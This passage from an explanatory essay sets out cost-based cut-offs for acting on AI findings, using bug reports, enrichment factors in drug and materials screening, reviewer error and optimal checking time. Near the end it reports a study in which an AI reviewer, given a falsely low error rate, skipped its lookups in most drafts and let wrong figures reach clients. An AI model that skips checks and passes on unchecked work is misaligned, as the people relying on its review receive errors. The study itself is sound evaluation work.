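The right-hand side is 99/16, or about 6, at a base rate of 1%, and 999/16, or about 62, at 0.1%. So the AI needs about ten times as much evidence to justify a report in the cleaner program.

*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, which compares animals' choices with the best possible ones, presents the same idea graphically. It scales each category's hump by how common the category is and by how likely a correct response is to earn a reward. The best criterion is where the scaled humps cross.

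The threshold of 6 applies to each finding separately, while the engineer's AI has a likelihood ratio of 16 only as an average over everything it reports. With normal curves, a finding that only just makes the list has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so its chance of being real is under 3%. The AI therefore reports too many findings for a program with ten flaws, and far too many for one with a single flaw.

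| Base rate | Cut-off | Recall | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Net gain per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Original | 80% | 5% | 14% | $3,925 |
| 1% | Best | 70% | 2.4% | 23% | about $4,370 |
| 0.1% | Original | 80% | 5% | 1.6% | −$1,860 |
| 0.1% | Best | 34% | 0.2% | 16% | about $180 |

At the lower base rate, the better cut-off turns a large loss into a small profit. The AI misses two-thirds of the flaws, but the engineer has only about two findings to check per 1,000 functions. When a list falls below break-even, it therefore makes sense to try a stricter cut-off before giving up on the tool. This works only if some findings have strong enough evidence, which here means a likelihood ratio above 62. If none do, the AI should report nothing.

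An AI that aimed for accuracy would choose a different cut-off. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) shows how much the best cut-off depends on the goal. Suppose an observer has to say whether an image appeared on the left or the right, and it usually appears on the left. To be right as often as possible, she should say "left" when in doubt. But if correct "right" answers earn much more than correct "left" ones, she may earn more by saying "right" when in doubt.

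Maximising accuracy treats a missed flaw and a false finding as equally bad, so L equals G and the threshold at a 1% base rate rises from 6 to 99. The AI would then report only functions it rated as more likely flawed than sound. It would find about 2.7 flaws with one false finding, and the engineer would gain about $2,130, less than half of what the best cut-off earns her. Accuracy is a poor target when flaws are rare, because an AI that reported nothing would classify 99% of the functions correctly, while the original AI, which earns her $3,925, classifies only 95% correctly.

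### Treatment thresholds and decision curves

Doctors face the same choice when they have to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm on average. It depends on the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With G for the benefit and L for the harm, the threshold is

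$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

With the engineer's figures, this is 50/850, or 5.9%, which is her break-even hit rate. Checking a finding corresponds to treating a patient. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor may never learn whether a patient she treated was ill, while the engineer finds out each time she checks.

Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses this threshold to compare diagnostic tests and prediction models. Its measure is net benefit, which counts the real findings and subtracts the false ones at an exchange rate that the threshold fixes. For n items,

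$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{real findings}}{n} - \frac{\text{false findings}}{n} \times \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

At the engineer's threshold, sixteen false findings cancel out one real one. Her list has 8 real findings and 49.5 false ones, so its net benefit is 4.9 per 1,000 functions, which means the list is worth as much to her as 4.9 real findings and no false ones. At $800 each, those findings are worth $3,925, the same as before.

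The method is most useful when people disagree about the value of finding a flaw relative to the effort of a check. A decision curve plots the net benefit of checking the AI's list over a range of thresholds, alongside curves for checking everything and checking nothing. For the 1,000-function program, checking the list beats both at any break-even rate between 0.2% and 14%, so the engineer and her manager could disagree about the value of a flaw by a factor of ten and still both want the list. The upper limit is the list's hit rate, and the lower limit is the chance that an unreported function has a flaw, which is 2 in 942.5. Below the lower limit, a flaw is worth so much relative to the effort of a check that the unreported functions are worth checking too.

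This assumes that an unreported function takes no longer to check than a reported one. It probably takes longer, because the engineer has no claim to test and has to read the whole function. The real lower limit would then be below 0.2%.

### Two settings of a code checker

Rajan's checker shows how the choice between two cut-offs depends on error costs. In its normal setting, it has a recall of 76% and a false alarm rate of 50%. Relaxing the rule for which security problems should fail a sample lowers the false alarm rate to 20%, but also lowers recall to 42%. The two settings have a d′ of about 0.7 and 0.6, which puts them on nearly the same ROC curve. The checker is therefore about equally good at telling buggy code from sound code in both settings, but reports less in the second.

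On the 99 samples, the quieter setting would flag about 30 buggy samples and 6 sound ones. The normal setting would flag about 24 more buggy samples and 8 more sound ones, which makes it the better choice unless the loss from a false finding is more than about 2.9 times the gain from a real one.

The table below gives the best option in two cases. In the first, the engineer's costs stay fixed and the base rate varies. In the second, the samples are Rajan's and the cost of a false finding varies, expressed as a multiple of the gain from a real one.

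| Best option | Base rate, at the engineer's costs | Cost of a false finding, on Rajan's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | below 2.9% | above 5.3 |
| Quieter setting (42% recall, 20% false alarms) | 2.9% to 5.2% | 2.9 to 5.3 |
| Normal setting (76% recall, 50% false alarms) | 5.2% to 11.5% | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Check everything | above 11.5% | below 1.2 |

The engineer's program has a base rate of 1%, so neither setting would be worth her time. In Rajan's own samples, 72% are buggy, so the engineer would do best to ignore the checker and look at everything. With her costs, the checker helps only when between about 3% and 12% of the code is faulty. This again assumes that unflagged code is as quick to check as flagged code.

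Rajan recommends the stricter regime for finance, healthcare and infrastructure, where a breach may cost millions, and warns that a 50% false alarm rate would tire ordinary developers. This advice fits the second column of costs. But even an expensive breach doesn't make the normal setting right at every base rate, because the more valuable it is to find a flaw, the stronger the case for checking everything.

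The figures for the quieter setting are weak evidence because Rajan gives them in one sentence, without counts, and writes elsewhere that the evaluation reports a single operating point. Many of the false alarms are also debatable. Six of the 14 sound samples that the checker flagged lacked code to handle unexpected errors, which Rajan regards as a fair complaint in business software even though the code works. If the engineer agreed, she would count those findings as real, and the false alarm rate would fall.

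Sometimes one option is better however missed bugs are weighed against false alarms. Rajan tried every combination of the four component programs on a subset of 29 samples. The full set caught 75% of the buggy samples with a 40% false alarm rate, while the two programs that look for logical errors and slow code caught 83% with the same false alarm rate. The pair is therefore better on those two measures, although Rajan argues that the full set covers security problems the pair would miss. The percentages imply that the subset had 24 buggy samples and 5 sound ones, so the pair caught only two more buggy samples than the full set.

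### A cut-off or a probability

The AI can apply the cut-off itself and send the engineer only the findings that pass, or it can send her every finding with a probability and let her apply the cut-off. The second approach depends on the AI being well calibrated, meaning, for example, that one in five of the findings it rates 20% likely are real.

To apply the cut-off well, the AI has to know the base rate, the costs and how well its evidence separates real flaws from false ones. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people put their criterion in the wrong place when they misjudge one of these three things. An AI may judge evidence very well and still not know how much a flaw matters to the person reading the report. OpenAI addresses this in its code reviewer by letting teams write their preferences into an instruction file for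 each repository or package, as Trębacz and colleagues explain.

With calibrated probabilities, the engineer can apply her own break-even rate and do as well as she would with an ideal cut-off. Two teams with different costs can therefore use the same output. Maniscalco and colleagues reach an equivalent result for confidence ratings. A person earns the most reward by reporting high confidence only above a fixed chance of being right, provided the odds at that point match the relative rewards. In their example, the chance is 84.3%, or odds of 5.37 to 1.

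Overstating the odds of a flaw does different damage from understating them. Suppose the AI ranks every function correctly and applies the 5.9% cut-off itself, but overstates the odds by a factor of four. The engineer's list grows to about 86 findings, 10% of them real, and her gain falls from $4,370 to about $3,000. If the AI understates the odds by the same factor, she gets only about ten findings, 46% of them real, and gains about $3,570. The second list looks excellent because its hit rate is twice that of the best possible list, but it omits more than half of the flaws, and she could not tell that from the list.

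If the AI sends probabilities instead, she makes the same mistakes at first, but she can learn from the results. If only 3% of the findings marked 10% turn out to be real, she can start treating "10%" as 3%. She needs a fair number of results to do this, because 100 findings would include about five real ones at a true rate of 5% and about two at a true rate of 2%, and that difference could easily be luck. She also has to check some findings she would normally skip, to learn how accurate the low probabilities are.

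The AI's probabilities can also be wrong when it moves to a new program. Suppose its developers calibrated it on code in which 10% of functions were flawed, but only 1% of the functions in the engineer's code are. The prior odds have fallen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, a factor of 11, so every probability it gives her is too high. A finding marked 40% has about a 5.7% chance of being a real flaw, which is just below break-even. She can correct for this by dividing the stated odds by 11, if she knows both base rates and if flaws look the same in both programs. Alternatively, the AI could report the likelihood ratio and let her supply the prior odds, since she may have better information about how carefully people have already searched the code.

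More computing time may help with calibration. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer with different amounts of computing time on serious problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of them even with little time, and more time mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. The test couldn't show whether new findings were correct, because it included only known problems.

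A simple correction works only if the AI has ranked its findings correctly. If it is overconfident about memory errors and underconfident about faulty permission checks, weak findings about memory will rank above strong findings about permissions, and no single cut-off will fix that. The engineer would have to keep separate records for each kind of flaw, with fewer results to learn from in each.

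## Enrichment over random selection

In the 1,000-function program, 14% of the functions on the engineer's list have a flaw, compared with 1% of all functions. A function on the list is therefore about 14 times as likely to be flawed as one she picks at random. This ratio is the enrichment factor:

$$\text{EF} = \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{base rate}} = \frac{13.9\%}{1\%} = 13.9$$

By Bayes' rule, enrichment also equals recall divided by the share of all items that the AI reports. Here, 80% divided by 5.75% is about 13.9. This is a little lower than the AI's likelihood ratio of 16, which is recall divided by the share of sound functions that the AI wrongly reports.

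Drug researchers use the enrichment factor to judge virtual screening. In this method, a program scores every compound in a large library by how likely it is to bind to a particular protein, and chemists test only the compounds with the best scores. Compounds that do bind are called actives. The enrichment factor for the top 1% of compounds by score is the fraction of them that are active, divided by the fraction of the whole library that is active.

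### A library of 10,000 compounds

Suppose a library has 10,000 compounds, of which 50 are active, a base rate of 0.5%. Chemists test the top 1% of the program's list, which is 100 compounds, and find 10 actives. The hit rate is 10% and the enrichment factor is 20.

A perfect program would have put all 50 actives in the top 100, for a hit rate of 50% and an enrichment factor of 100. If the library had 500 actives, a perfect program would fill the top 100 with actives, but the factor would be only 20 because the base rate would be 5%. A factor of 20 is therefore the best possible result in the second library but only a fifth of the best possible in the first. In general, the factor can't exceed 1 divided by the share selected or 1 divided by the base rate, whichever is smaller.

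This ceiling can hide differences between programs. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, point out that DUD-E, a widely used test set, has only about 61 decoys (compounds presumed inactive) for each active. This keeps the factor from going much above 60, though it could go much higher in real libraries, where actives are far rarer. They propose scoring a set of actives and a set of random compounds separately, then dividing the share of actives above the cut-off by the share of random compounds above it. This is recall divided by the share selected, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of actives in the test set. For one neural network, the standard factor for the top 0.1% was 42 and theirs was 77. For the top 1%, where the ceiling mattered less, the factors were 21 and 23.

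The factor is also unstable when there are few actives. In a library of 1,000 compounds with 5 actives, the top 1% is ten compounds. One active among them gives a factor of 20, two give 40, and none gives zero. Shuffling the list would give a factor of 20 or more about one time in twenty.

### Where the hits fall in the list

Suppose two programs each put 10 actives in their top 100, one in places 1 to 10 and the other in places 91 to 100. Both lists have an enrichment factor of 20, but a chemist who can run only 20 tests would find ten actives with the first list and none with the second. The factor also doesn't reflect where the actives outside the top 100 rank, which could be just below it or at the very bottom.

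The area under the ROC curve does use the whole list. It is the chance that a randomly chosen active ranks above a randomly chosen inactive compound. But it depends on the average rank of the actives, so a few actives near the bottom can cancel out excellent results at the top, where all the testing happens. Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, called this the early recognition problem and proposed a measure known as BEDROC, short for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC. It gives each active a weight that shrinks with its position:

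$$\text{weight} = e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here x is the active's rank as a fraction of the list's length, and BEDROC rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. At the usual setting, α = 20, the top 8% of the list accounts for about 80% of the weight.

That setting wouldn't much help the chemist with 20 tests. In a list of 10,000 compounds, actives in places 1 to 10 have an average weight of 0.99, and those in places 91 to 100 have 0.83. Discounted cumulative gain, which *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) applies to the top 100 compounds, separates these two cases more sharply. It divides the credit for each active by the logarithm of its position, so a list with actives in places 1 to 10 would score three times as high as one with actives in places 91 to 100.

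In *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening*, Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009) found in simulations that giving too much weight to the first few places makes a measure worse at distinguishing a good program from luck, a "seesaw effect". They also showed that the score a program needs to beat chance depends on the number of actives. In a list of 1,000 compounds, a BEDROC of 0.18 is better than 95% of random orderings if there are 20 actives, but not if there are five.

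These measures are useful for comparing programs before chemists have decided how many compounds to test. A chemist who has already decided to test 20 can just compare the hit rates in each program's top 20.

### Crystals and scientific papers

Materials scientists call the same ratio the discovery acceleration factor. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) tested how well AI models pick out stable crystals from 215,488 candidates. Researchers check a candidate by running a quantum-mechanical simulation. Simulations of this type use up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British supercomputer. About 15% of the candidates were stable in simulation, so the factor could not exceed 6.5. In results from December 2024, the best model had a hit rate of 77% and a factor of 5.04. Among the 10,000 crystals it ranked as most stable, the factor was 6.33, which corresponds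 to a hit rate of about 97%. The drug library above had a much higher factor, 20, but a hit rate of only 10%.

People who review scientific literature turn the measure round. A medical review has to find nearly every relevant study, so reviewers fix recall, usually at 95%, and ask how much reading the AI saves. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) gives the standard formula, work saved over sampling. With r for recall,

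$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of papers left unread} - (1 - r)$$

The subtraction is needed because someone reading in random order could also skip 5% of the papers and expect to find 95% of the relevant ones. In simulations of past reviews, *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020) found that the screening tool ASReview saved 83% of the work on average. By the formula, a reviewer using it would read about 12% of the papers to find 95% of the relevant ones, an enrichment factor of about 8. The engineer's AI saves 74% of the work at its recall of 80%.

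Work saved also has a ceiling, which is about 90% if one paper in twenty is relevant but below 50% if half of them are. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a rescaled version that avoids this. It equals the share of irrelevant papers the reviewer can skip, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Neither version accounts for differences in reading time between papers. Results can also vary between identical runs. In *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), seven runs of the same command on papers about statins gave figures up to 14 percentage points apart for the same part of the data.

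### A drug search with a random control group

Most published enrichment factors come from retrospective tests, in which researchers hide known active compounds in a test set and see how high a program ranks them. A prospective study tests compounds whose effects are still unknown. To measure enrichment, it also needs a group of compounds chosen at random. *Active learning framework leveraging transcriptomics identifies modulators of disease phenotypes* (DeMeo, Nesbitt and colleagues, 2025) included such a group.

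DrugReflector is a program that ranks compounds by how likely they are to produce a desired change in a cell's gene activity. Researchers used it to look for compounds that turn human blood stem cells into the precursors of the cells that make platelets. They tested 107 compounds from the program's top 1,000, and 21 worked, a hit rate of 19.6%. Of 87 compounds picked at random from the same collection, one worked, a base rate of 1.1%, so the enrichment factor was about 17. In a second search, for compounds that produce precursors of red blood cells, 13 of 81 selected compounds worked, compared with 1 of 85 random ones, for a factor of about 13.

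The selected compounds were clearly better than the random ones. If they had been no better, the chance of at least 21 of the first 22 hits being among them would be less than 1 in 10,000. The enrichment factor is much less certain because each base rate depends on a single hit. One more hit in the first random group would have reduced the factor from 17 to about 9. The 95% confidence interval for that base rate is 0.2% to 6.2%, so the factor could be anywhere from about 3 to nearly 100, even ignoring the uncertainty in the program's own hit rate.

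Most of the researchers work at Cellarity, the company behind the program, but they retested many of the hits on cells from two more donors. For the platelet precursors, 13 of the 15 compounds with usable results worked in both donors, compared with 5 of 10 for the red blood cell precursors.

Calculating an enrichment factor requires the hit rate of random selection as well as the model's. In *Efficient Discovery of Potent AKR1B10 Inhibitors Using Co-folding Model Boltz‑2*, Kawano, Ikari and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 50,240 compounds for ones that block an enzyme found in various cancers. They tested 40, and 28 of them (70%) worked. They compared this with the 1% to 10% that traditional virtual screening usually achieves, but they didn't test a random sample of the library. If 1% of the library would have passed the same test, the enrichment factor was 70, and if 0.1% would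 have, it was 700.

Either base rate is plausible. According to *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery*, reported hit rates for most large laboratory screens are well below 1%, and one screen of 284,220 compounds found 51 actives, or 0.018%. Researchers are less likely to publish a screen that finds nothing, so the published rates are probably too high.

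### Break-even enrichment

Dividing the break-even hit rate, p*, by the base rate, π, gives the enrichment factor that a list needs to break even:

$$\text{EF}^* = \frac{p^*}{\pi}$$

The engineer's break-even hit rate is 5.9%, so at a base rate of 1% she needs an enrichment factor of at least 5.9 over random selection. The AI's factor is 14, which makes its list worth checking. At a base rate of 0.1%, the list isn't worth checking because she needs a factor of 59 and the AI reaches only 16.

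| Base rate | Enrichment needed | The AI's enrichment | Gain or loss per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 | 16 | −$37 |
| 1% | 5.9 | 14 | $68 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 6.4 | $494 |

The AI has the same recall and false alarm rate in every row, but its enrichment is highest where checking its findings loses money and lowest where checking them earns the most. In the last row, the engineer needs an enrichment factor below 1 to break even, so even functions chosen at random would be worth checking if they took no longer to check than reported ones.

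A tool with an enrichment factor of 100 would lose the engineer about $41 per finding if only one function in 10,000 had a flaw, because 99% of its findings would be false. A tool with a factor of 1.5 would earn her about $14 per finding if one function in 20 had a flaw. Fixed grades for enrichment are therefore unhelpful. *Prodrug-ML*, which predicts which compounds could serve as prodrugs, cites a scale on which a factor below 2 is minimal and one of 40 or more is "extremely high". At a base rate of 0.1%, a factor of 40 means a hit rate of 4%, which is below the engineer's break-even rate.

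Brocidiacono and colleagues set a much higher target, an enrichment factor of around 1,000. Laboratories regularly test hundreds of thousands of random compounds against a protein, while a virtual screen typically suggests hundreds, so it would need that much enrichment to find as many actives. But a virtual screen can be profitable with far less. At a base rate of 0.1%, random testing takes 1,000 tests per active, while a program with a factor of 20 takes 50. If an active is worth 100 tests, the virtual screen makes a profit and the random screen makes a large loss, even though it finds many more actives.

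The enrichment factor is most useful for predicting a hit rate before anyone checks the findings. If a tool had a factor of 14 on one program and the next program has a similar base rate, multiplying the new base rate by 14 gives the expected hit rate. The base rates have to be similar because the factor changes with the base rate. In the table, the same AI's factor falls from 14 to 6.4 when the base rate rises from 1% to 10%.

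### Choosing a fairer baseline

Few people choose at random what to check. An engineer looking for security flaws would probably start with the code that handles passwords or files from strangers. The AI's list in the example has an enrichment factor of 14 over random selection, but it makes the engineer only about four times as fast as she would be searching unaided.

DeMeo and colleagues defend the random baseline by arguing that drug companies usually do test whole libraries, and that a random sample doesn't depend on how well someone has set up a rival method. Those are good reasons to include it, but one group of their hits consisted of tyrosine kinase inhibitors, and other researchers had already observed that kinase inhibitors can push blood stem cells in this direction. A biologist who knew that literature might have done much better than random choice, and the study doesn't show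 how large the program's advantage over such a biologist would have been.

Simple rules can also be hard to beat. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) tested a method that involves no learning and scores each compound by its similarity to the closest known active. Its median enrichment factor for the top 1% was 4.15, meaning a hit rate about four times that of random selection. Leading neural networks that model molecules in three dimensions did about as well, so they had no advantage over this simple method.

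The choice of baseline affects whether the engineer should use the AI at all, but not whether she should check a finding already on her list.

### Easy decoys and leaked answers

A retrospective test can overstate enrichment if the decoys are too easy to recognise. DUD-E takes its actives and decoys from different databases. Its designers matched the two groups on basic chemical properties, but subtle differences remain. Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, describe several sources of bias in the set. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, a review, reports that neural networks trained on DUD-E could tell actives from decoys using only the compound, even when they were also given the protein's structure. Such a network has learned which database a compound came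 from, which doesn't help it find actives in a new library.

Brocidiacono and colleagues built a harder test, BayesBind, which draws its actives and random compounds from the same source. AutoDock Vina, a popular docking program, had a median best enrichment of 32 on DUD-E and about 3 on BayesBind. Easy decoys may not explain the whole drop. The actives in DUD-E also bind more tightly, which makes them easier to find, and every random compound in BayesBind is known to act on some protein, which may make it harder to rule out.

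Leakage is a separate problem, in which the training data already contain the test answers or close relatives of them. Kawano and colleagues found that all 132 known inhibitors in their retrospective test could have been in their model's training data, so they treated the model's enrichment factor of 8.7 as a sanity check and relied on the 40 compounds they tested in the laboratory. Brocidiacono and colleagues designed their data to prevent leakage, yet a simple nearest-neighbour lookup beat every other model they tried. They suspect that a few protein-compound pairs similar to those in the test set slipped into the training set, and say that a single such pair can raise the lookup's score enormously.

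Some very large factors also depend on a generous definition of a hit. *Ultra-large library screening with an evolutionary algorithm in Rosetta (REvoLd)* reports maximum enrichments of 869 to 1,622 over random sampling. A hit there is a molecule with a good enough computed score, and such scores tend to overrate molecules with certain structural features. The figures show that the algorithm finds high-scoring molecules efficiently, but not how many of them would bind to the protein in a laboratory.

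### Near-duplicates of known hits

Even real actives may be of little use if chemists already have very similar compounds. Suppose 30 of the 50 actives in the 10,000-compound library closely resemble known drugs, including 8 of the 10 in the program's top 100. If only the remaining, new actives count, the hit rate falls from 10% to 2% and the base rate from 0.5% to 0.2%, so the enrichment factor drops from 20 to 10. The chemists then need 50 tests for each useful result instead of 10.

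Researchers can reduce the problem by grouping similar compounds and taking one from each group, as Brocidiacono and colleagues did when they built BayesBind. Kawano and colleagues grouped the 867 compounds that passed their model's cut-off and picked a varied set to test. They also checked that the tested compounds differed in structure from the 132 known inhibitors, so their 70% hit rate doesn't come from rediscovering them.

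Riebesell and colleagues removed crystals that matched the training data or one another, but some overlap remained. About 33,000 crystals in their test set are stable when compared with materials in the existing database. Only about 20,000 are stable when also compared with each other, because many are competing arrangements of the same elements. They kept the larger figure because, under the smaller one, adding a new crystal could turn an earlier success into a failure. They acknowledge that this choice may make the models look better than they are.

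## Checkers who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the engineer never misjudges a finding. Suppose instead that she recognises only 80% of the real ones and dismisses the rest as false. A real finding still takes her two hours to check, but its average value to her falls from $1,000 to $800. Subtracting the $200 cost of checking leaves $600, which covers the cost of dismissing twelve false findings rather than sixteen. Her break-even hit rate rises from 5.9% to 50/650, or 7.7%.

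Her list has a hit rate of 14%, so it is still worth checking, but her gain falls from $3,925 to $2,325. She could miss almost half of the real findings before the list started to lose money.

She can also make the opposite mistake and accept a finding that is false. She then "fixes" code that was sound, which wastes time and may introduce a new bug. Let s be the share of real findings she recognises, b the share of false findings she accepts, and H the harm from each wrong acceptance. Her break-even hit rate is then

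$$p^* = \frac{w\,t_F + bH}{sV - w(t_T - t_F) + bH}$$

If she accepts 5% of false findings and each one does $500 of harm, the break-even rate rises again, from 7.7% to 11.1%. Her gain on the list drops to about $1,090. On average she accepts 6.4 real flaws and 2.5 false findings, so 28% of what she accepts is wrong. If she accepted more than about 9% of the false findings, she would do better to ignore the list.

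### Rare targets

These figures treat the reviewer's error rate as fixed, but it can rise when there is less to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) that people searching images do badly when their target is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Later work has found the effect many times. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Radiologists miss as many as 30% of their targets, and baggage screeners as many as 95%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that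 appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If the effect were as strong for bug reports, a list that would be profitable with a perfect reviewer could lose money, because its low hit rate would make the reviewer miss more real findings. At a 10% hit rate, a perfect reviewer earns $35 per finding. A reviewer who misses 40% of the real findings loses $5 per finding, because her break-even hit rate is 11.1%.

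The low-prevalence effect may well be weaker for bug reports. The experiments mostly involve people scanning pictures for an object that could be anywhere or absent, while an engineer checking a bug report has a specific claim about a specific function and can run the code. But expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards.

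Researchers disagree about how easy it is to prevent people from missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many of these misses are slips made in haste. When observers had a chance to correct their last response, they caught their mistakes. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only one helped people find more rare targets. It added short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

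That trade-off may not be worth making. On a list with a 10% hit rate, recognising another 10% of the real findings earns the engineer an average of $10 per finding on the list. But there are nine false findings for each real one, so she loses that gain if she accepts another 2.2% of the false ones, which cost $500 each.

Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looking for several targets at once missed more of the rarer ones, and rewards reduced the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter checking sessions might work better than telling people to be careful.

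### How long to check

A reviewer who spends longer on each item will miss less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher, models how long the reviewer should spend. The model covers errors in an AI-written draft, such as a wrong figure in a financial brief, rather than lists of findings.

The model borrows a law from Koopman, who studied search for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is

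$$1 - e^{-t/\kappa}$$

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With a κ of 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first 5 minutes and 86% in the first 10. Each extra minute achieves less than the one before.

Let q be the share of drafts with an error. After t minutes, the chance that a draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q·e^(−t/κ). Another minute finds it with a chance of about 1 in κ. Finding it saves M − r minutes, where M is the time the error would cost later and r is the time it takes to repair now. She should stop when one more minute of checking saves only one minute on average, which happens when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to

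$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{M - r}$$

Solving for t gives the best checking time:

$$t^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}$$

If q is already below q†, she shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours, so q† is about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts that still have an error afterwards |
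|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A better AI saves the reviewer time, but the finished work is no more accurate until the AI is good enough to go unchecked. Until then, she always stops checking at the same level of remaining risk. She will let fewer errors through only if errors become quicker to find or she has reason to care more about missing them. If sources and tests halved κ, for example, q† would fall to about 0.42%.

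Trusting the AI too much has the opposite effect. Suppose the reviewer thinks errors are m times rarer than they are. As long as she still checks a little, she lets through m times as many errors, and her expected loss in minutes, including the later cost of those errors, is

$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

With m = 10, she spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall. If she instead thought errors were ten times more common than they are, she would lose only 7 minutes. She should therefore lean towards assuming a high error rate when she is unsure of it.

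She also needs a lot of evidence before she can stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, she would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

The exact formulas depend on three strong assumptions: a draft has at most one error that matters, the reviewer never flags a correct figure, and she decides in advance how long to look. Lijo found that the logarithmic formula no longer held under other search laws, although over-trust still never made the work slower or better. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, better AI lets slightly more errors through, with the share rising from 0.60% when 30% of drafts have an error to 0.84% when 2% do.

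The same law applies when the engineer looks for proof that a finding is real. Suppose she needs half an hour on average to prove a real finding, and never finds proof of a false one. If her time costs $100 an hour and a flaw is worth $1,000, she should give up once the chance that the finding is real falls to 5%. On a list with a 14% hit rate, she would reach that point after about 34 minutes on a finding, and would confirm two-thirds of the real ones. On a list with a 50% hit rate, she would search for almost an hour and a half before giving up, and would confirm 95% of them. So she should miss a larger share of the real findings on a list with a lower hit rate, even if her attention never lapses, because a long search for an unlikely flaw costs more than it is expected to return.

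### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings, and some of the drafts contained one planted error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the drafts and could look up the true figures one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

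When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was abrupt, whereas the formula predicts a gradual one. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from nothing to all nine between error rates of 2% and 5%. Looking up all nine lines caught every planted error, so the experiment couldn't test whether errors level off at q†.

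The result on over-trust was clearer. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts had an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer then checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, the over-trusting reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work.

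Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 cases, it noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the problem was that it looked too rarely rather than misreading what it found.

This is a small study of one AI model, with costs written into its instructions. For evidence on people, Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have had little reason to check carefully in an experiment. The published data can't separate these explanations.

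### GDPval's review formula

Time spent checking limits how much an AI can speed up a job, however accurate it is. The paper on GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on real-world work tasks, includes a formula for this, which Lijo re-examines. It has the same form as the earlier sum for the cost of delegating a task to an AI, but counts minutes. If a is the share of drafts that an expert accepts after review,

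$$\text{expected time} = \text{drafting} + \text{review} + (1-a) \times \text{time to do the task unaided}$$

The expert takes 404 minutes to do the task unaided and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If she accepts drafts at that rate and does the task herself after rejecting one, she takes 360 minutes on average, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If she instead asks for new drafts until one is good enough, she takes an average of (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast.

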